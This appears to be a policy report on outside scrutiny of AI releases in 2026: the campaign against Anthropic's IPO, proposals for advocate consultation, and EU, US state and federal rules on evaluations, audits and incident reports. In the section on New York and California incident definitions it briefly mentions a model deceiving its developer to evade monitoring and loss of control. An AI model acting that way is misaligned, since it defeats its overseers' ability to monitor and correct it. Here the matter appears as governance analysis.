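On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organised a much harsher attack. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which it gathered signatures for, said that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, and has weakened its pledges. It concluded that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the center also said Anthropic had presented self-improvement to investors as a core advantage and had lobbied to weaken safety bills.

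Anthropic did drop its unilateral commitment to pause, as critics say, and it does use its models to build their successors. Its lobbying record is more mixed. Exame recalls that Anthropic proposed changes to California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, without formally backing it. In 2025 it supported SB 53, a less strict bill. The center argues that Anthropic supports rules it already meets and resists those that would get in its way. "Not a safe AI company" is also ambiguous, because it can mean that Anthropic is worse than it pretends or that it is worse than other labs. The signatories offered no comparison to support the second reading. Leaders of the Future of Life Institute signed, although the institute had given Anthropic its best grade the year before. That grade was a C+, so the two positions are consistent.

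At least 80 prominent people had signed the statement by the first day, The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reported, and more than 1,000 by November 24. They ranged from Joep Meindertsma, the founder of the protest group PauseAI, to Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to develop AI as fast as possible. Thomas Dietterich, who had refused to take part in the AI Impacts survey because of its alarming questions, also signed. Dellinger attributed this breadth partly to vague wording and partly to self-interest. Verdon, for example, objects that Anthropic might impose safety rules on everyone else, and another signatory, Igor Babuschkin, co-founded its competitor xAI. Nathan Lambert, who campaigns for openly available models, agreed that Anthropic seeks power but found the statement too strong to sign.

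Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, claimed that "numerous" safety groups agreed in private but feared losing funding or relationships. He named none of them, so nobody can check his claim. If he is right, more advocates disagree with Anthropic than have said so publicly, and the company's close ties to the safety community partly protect it from criticism there.

Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment, and Amodei's reply to Calvin remains the company's best answer to most of the charges. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the share sale went ahead and raised more than $81 billion, a record. The signatories had made no specific demand, so it is hard to imagine what Anthropic could have done to satisfy them.

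Twelve days after the statement, Amodei announced the 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model to develop later ones. The wait restricts the activity that the signatories had criticised. But Amodei had argued for a slower pace since September, and earlier in November METR had reported on the company's acceleration. Anthropic had also completed its share sale by then. The statement may have added some urgency but is unlikely to have been the main cause.

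### Should advocates have a formal say before a release?

All the pressure described so far came from outside the release process. A lab could instead give advocates a regular role before each release, such as a seat on an advisory panel.

Amodei's statement that "society must have a say in how this technology is used" is part of the argument for consulting outside advocates. At present the companies decide when to listen. Anthropic once worked with the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project to have about 1,000 Americans revise the constitution that describes how Claude should behave. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* calls such exercises "dressed up 'market research'", because the company alone chooses whether and how to use the result. Advocates might also raise matters that technical evaluators do not look for, such as a model's effects on translators or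 on people in a mental health crisis.

There are four main objections.

Someone who has never had access to a model cannot say whether its protections against misuse will hold, and consulting a panel might take time that SecureBio or Apollo could have used for tests. These are good reasons to leave measurement to evaluators. But releasing a model also requires judging how much risk strangers should bear for the sake of the benefits, and knowing how to test a model gives nobody special authority on that.

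Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, an opinion piece written on the day of Anthropic's listing, accused the groups behind the November statement of wanting to take power from ordinary people for themselves. Neither the advocates nor the labs' executives were elected, so the advocates' lack of a mandate is a better argument for involving governments or randomly chosen citizens than for leaving companies alone. It is also difficult to decide which advocates to invite. A panel drawn from the statement's signatories could include both Meindertsma and Verdon, who would give opposite advice about almost any model.

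Speed is one difficulty, since labs already give some evaluators only a few days. Amodei said in February 2026 that he would not yet bring representative government into writing Claude's constitution because legislatures are so slow. Groups that want to stop development altogether pose a deeper difficulty. If a group would oppose every release, a lab learns nothing about a particular model from the group's objection to it. Obsolete objects that nobody asked the public whether to build AGI at all, and a panel that meets two weeks before a launch cannot address that.

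Consultation risks capture, because a lab that chooses its own critics can choose polite ones and then announce that it consulted civil society. Critics who value the invitation may soften their advice to keep it, and Hendrycks says something like this has already happened without any panel. Advocates also have backers. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) argues that industry insiders are promoting much of the hostility to safety groups. But he concedes that well-funded groups are working hard to spread their message about AI risk, and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism. Johnston runs one of the advocacy groups and signed the November statement.

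Even the sympathetic experts whom GovAI surveyed in 2023 were lukewarm about giving other people notice of a release or a say in it.

These objections are strong reasons not to give advocates a vote or a veto, but much weaker reasons to deny them a right to ask questions. Planning authorities commonly publish a building application, invite objections for a few weeks, and then decide. A lab could likewise publish a summary of a model's known faults and intended safeguards before release, accept written questions from anyone, and print its answers in the system card. An independent body would have to choose which questions the lab must answer, or the lab would pick the easy ones. The summary would have to leave out details of unfixed security flaws that attackers might use. The delay would also cost a lab money if its competitors did not accept the same rule, which is the reason Anthropic gave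 for abandoning its promise to pause alone.

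## Does the law require labs to consult anyone?

No existing law gives advocates the right to question a lab before a release. The European and American rules on frontier models mostly require labs to publish documents and report to governments, and often these aren't due until the day of release. Only a European code of practice commits labs to outside testing before release, but signing it is voluntary and it has exceptions.

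### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that put general-purpose models on the European market. Its strictest duties apply to the makers of models with "systemic risk", roughly those as capable as the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations (single steps of arithmetic) has systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, the makers of these models must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attackers.

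Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains that a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the criteria, or of the company expecting it to. The Commission can therefore learn of a model before its release, but the company does not need permission to release it. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also had the power to request information, gain access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

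The Act recommends outside evaluators without requiring them, NPR reported. The fuller commitments are in the voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and which the Commission accepts as a way to show compliance. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, considered its safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects labs to test their models. Under that chapter, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company that signs must take these steps with a new frontier model:

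1. It adopts a safety framework at least two weeks before release and sends an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator.

2. It assesses the model's risks, always including weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation.

3. It has qualified independent evaluators test the model for these risks, in addition to its own staff.

4. It decides, by criteria it has written itself, whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must hold the model back, restrict it or add protections, and then assess it again.

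5. It gives the AI Office a full report on the model by the day of release. A company acting in good faith can send an interim report and take up to 15 more business days over the rest.

6. After release, it gives several independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards.

Evaluators count as independent only if they do not depend on the lab for money, operations or management. They must have enough time, which for most tests means at least 20 business days. SecureBio had a fifth of that time with Astra.

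A lab can skip the outside tests if the new model is no more capable or dangerous than one that has already gone through the whole process. It can also skip them if it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risks. A lab could abuse this second exception by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept, though it would have to justify itself to the AI Office.

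The Code also comes closer than any other rule to making labs explain whether advice changes their decisions. A lab's framework must describe whether input from outsiders, including governments, affects its decision to proceed, and by what process. For each model, the lab must also report how it made the decision and whether the outside evaluators' findings played a part. A lab may answer that they played no part, but it must answer in writing to a regulator, which is more than any lab's own framework requires. The public may see only a summary.

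### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed similar laws. All three laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure, and put most of the duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

California's *SB 53* (2025) took effect first, in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report on each new model before or at its release. The framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The report on each model must state how far outside evaluators were involved, so a lab that consulted nobody could comply by saying so.

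The duty to follow the framework can turn a voluntary promise into a legal one. If a lab promises outside testing in its framework and then skips it, the state can seek a penalty. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, caps the penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For any company large enough to face it, $1 million is less than 0.2% of yearly revenue. A lab can also drop the promise if it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. Because OpenAI keeps a separate document for complying with AI laws, a state may be unable to enforce what the company promises in its better-known Preparedness Framework.

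The New York law gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California allows 15 days. Both define such incidents narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke this and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the laws cover it.

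New York also requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement before developing or running a frontier model in the state. The statement covers owners, addresses and contacts, not safety.

Legislators in all three states considered mandatory audits, but only Illinois kept them. New York dropped the third-party audits in earlier drafts from its final law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul had objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). An earlier draft of California's law required yearly audits starting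 in 2030, to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow, according to the California State Assembly's bill analysis, *SB 53*. The enacted law does not require them.

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed its law in July 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Most of the law takes effect at the start of 2027, but the audits begin in 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version printed before the governor signed it, a large developer must hire an auditor every year and show it unredacted documents. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the result, and neither may have a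 financial interest in the other. If Anthropic still holds its investment in Goodfire, that would rule Goodfire out as Anthropic's auditor, but not as OpenAI's. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

These audits check whether a company obeyed the law and its own framework, not whether a particular model is safe enough to release. An auditor may examine a release many months after it happens. An audit could still reveal that a lab had promised to consult outsiders and had not done so.

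The computing threshold may weaken all three laws. On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If the states count operations in the same way, the laws do not cover those models, though they may well exceed the European threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to change the definition.

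### The federal government

Federal review of new models is formally voluntary. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 called for a framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised companies to prepare for classified tests and to consider whether to allow for the 30 days when setting launch dates.

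The order imposes no licences, permits or compulsory clearance (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Trump had been due to sign a broader version on May 21 but postponed it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and other industry figures. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) attributes the withdrawal to worries about American competitiveness.

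The labs had a say in the framework, but advocates did not. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft and sent in edits in late July, according to a Politico report cited by Fortune (2026). Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House then decided to show the finished framework only to selected companies. Five Democratic senators pressed for details. On September 9 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) sent Trump a coalition letter asking him to publish the framework and develop it in the open. In early November The Information reported that the administration still refused to release information about it.

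The government has also used compulsion. On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department invoked export controls, which limit what technology may go abroad, and Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 until July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an analysis in Lawfare, argues that this suspension and the restricted rollout of GPT-5.6 amount to a licensing system in practice. These are the clearest recent cases of an outsider overriding a lab's plans, and the government acted before its own review framework was ready.

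On September 29 the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with Trump at the White House. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company agreed to:

- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure they do not break into other systems;
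- have an internal team check that this monitoring works;
- work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing;
- have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and make sure that someone fixes the problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that about ten people would oversee it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). It creates no regulatory requirements, although the signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law later (Infosecurity Magazine, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It also has no penalties and does not settle who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply (NDTV Profit, 2026, *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement*).

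The accord is still a change of attitude. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that Trump's officials had distrusted the best-qualified evaluators because of their links to effective altruism, and that Sacks, who attended the signing lunch, has dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". But the promised auditor would check a company's controls and would have no duty to test each model before its release. Anthropic could plausibly meet that part of the accord with the Accenture partnership it had announced 11 days earlier.

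### Lawsuits

Some opponents have asked judges to impose limits that legislators have not. Florida's attorney general has sued for limits on new models. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and cite the companies' own warnings, according to Claims Journal. Neither suit appears to have stopped a model, though the San Francisco case was barely three weeks old in early December. A court order could give advocates far more power over a lab than any consultation would, but only after a long and expensive case.

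### The rules compared

| Rule | Publish | Report | Give access | Be audited | Consult advocates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Summary of training content | Notice of the model, and serious incidents | To the Commission, if it asks | No | No |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Summaries of the framework and model report, where needed | Framework before release, full model report by release, and incidents | To outside evaluators before and after release, with exceptions | Security reviews in some cases | Encouraged only |
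| California SB 53 | Framework, and a report by release | Incidents within 15 days, and risks of internal use | No | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Framework, and a report by release | Incidents within 72 hours, and risks of internal use | No | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 and 2028 | Framework, and a report by release | Incidents within 72 hours, and risks of internal use | To the auditor | Yearly from 2028 | No |
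| June 2026 executive order (voluntary) | No | No | To the government, up to 30 days before release | No | No |
| White House accord (voluntary) | No | To the company's own board | To the auditor | Promised, without penalties | No |

None of these rules requires a lab to consult advocates. In the Code's preamble, signatories recognise the importance of engaging expert or lay representatives of civil society. But the Code lists community consultations among several optional ways to gather information about risks, so a lab could sign it and hold no consultation without breaking a commitment.

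Advocates have had more influence on the rules than on releases. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter said they had incorporated feedback from civil society as well as from companies. The Code also gives advocacy groups with capable testers one way to test a model after its release. Labs must publish the criteria by which they choose evaluators for free access, and these groups could apply. A lab may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its disclosure procedure, and normally may not delay their findings by more than 30 business days. These terms are better than those most evaluators get before a release, but they apply when the model is already on sale.

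Several of the rules cover internal deployment, but none requires a lab to consult an outsider before staff start using a model. The EU Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. OpenAI's Internal Model 1, which the company never intended to release, would probably be excluded. For models that do reach the market, the Code requires signatories to assess risks during development and describe how they have used the model, including to build other models. However, the AI Office may not receive that description until the day of release.

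The state laws are more direct, because they cover large enough models whether or not anyone outside the lab can use them. Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they manage the risks of internal use. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. California lets a company set another reasonable schedule, but in New York the regulator must agree to the change. An official might therefore read about a model months after staff began using it, and would see only the lab's own conclusions about the risk. The states keep the summaries confidential.

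### Should the law make outside testing compulsory?

Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who complained that labs hold all the bargaining power, told NPR that the law should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. At present, if an evaluator wants 20 business days and a lab offers four, the lab can launch on schedule without the test. If the law required a 20-day independent test before release, the lab would have to agree, find another evaluator or delay the release.

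The second half of Kokotajlo's proposal matters as much as the first. Only requiring labs to hire an evaluator would do little to help strict evaluators, because labs could still choose a more lenient one. The Illinois law has this weakness, because the company chooses and pays its auditor.

Another argument for a legal requirement is that publishing documents is not enough if nobody can check them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes a report commissioned by California's governor, which concluded that "transparency alone is insufficient". The report described how tobacco companies misled the public despite the available evidence. The group feared that, without outside verification, the state would enforce SB 53 only against fairly blatant violations. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but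 a regulator who sees only a lab's own summary will seldom know that a statement is false.

Hatheway (2026) made a similar objection to federal review in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, a month before Trump signed his order. Hatheway argued that a review without consequences is not real oversight, and that a process designed with the companies under review is not independent. Hatheway compared the labs with drug companies, which must run clinical trials under rules set by a regulator. The comparison is a better argument for compulsory standards than for outside testers, since drug companies generally pay for and organise their own trials. Unlike the labs, however, they cannot sell a product without a regulator's approval.

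The case for voluntary arrangements rests partly on competition. If American labs had to wait for tests that Chinese labs could skip, they might lose their lead. A similar worry led Trump to withdraw his first order. Evaluators are also scarce. California's legislators would have delayed compulsory audits until 2030, and the Code excuses labs that cannot find anyone qualified. A sudden legal requirement could overwhelm the few good organisations or attract firms that approve whatever they see. Tests also go out of date quickly, so a statute that named specific tests might soon require labs to run useless ones. Voluntary agreements can change in weeks, and a lab may show an evaluator more if it does not fear being fined over the findings.

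These arguments work better against writing detailed tests into law than against setting minimum terms. A rule guaranteeing evaluators enough time, access to a version of the model without safeguards and the freedom to publish would remain relevant after particular tests became outdated. The competition argument is harder to answer, because any compulsory wait puts companies at some disadvantage. But Anthropic still faced the sudden withdrawal of two models in June under voluntary review, and a published rule would at least let a company plan for a delay.

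A compulsory system would also need someone to decide who is qualified. Labs would be tempted to favour lenient evaluators, and the Trump administration might exclude much of the safety community. The EU's Code reduces both problems by listing qualifications, such as a relevant doctorate, having developed a widely used test, or three years' experience, and by requiring the lab to explain its choice to the regulator. Illinois requires auditors to have experience of employing or working with experts in the safety of frontier models, but leaves the company to find the auditors.
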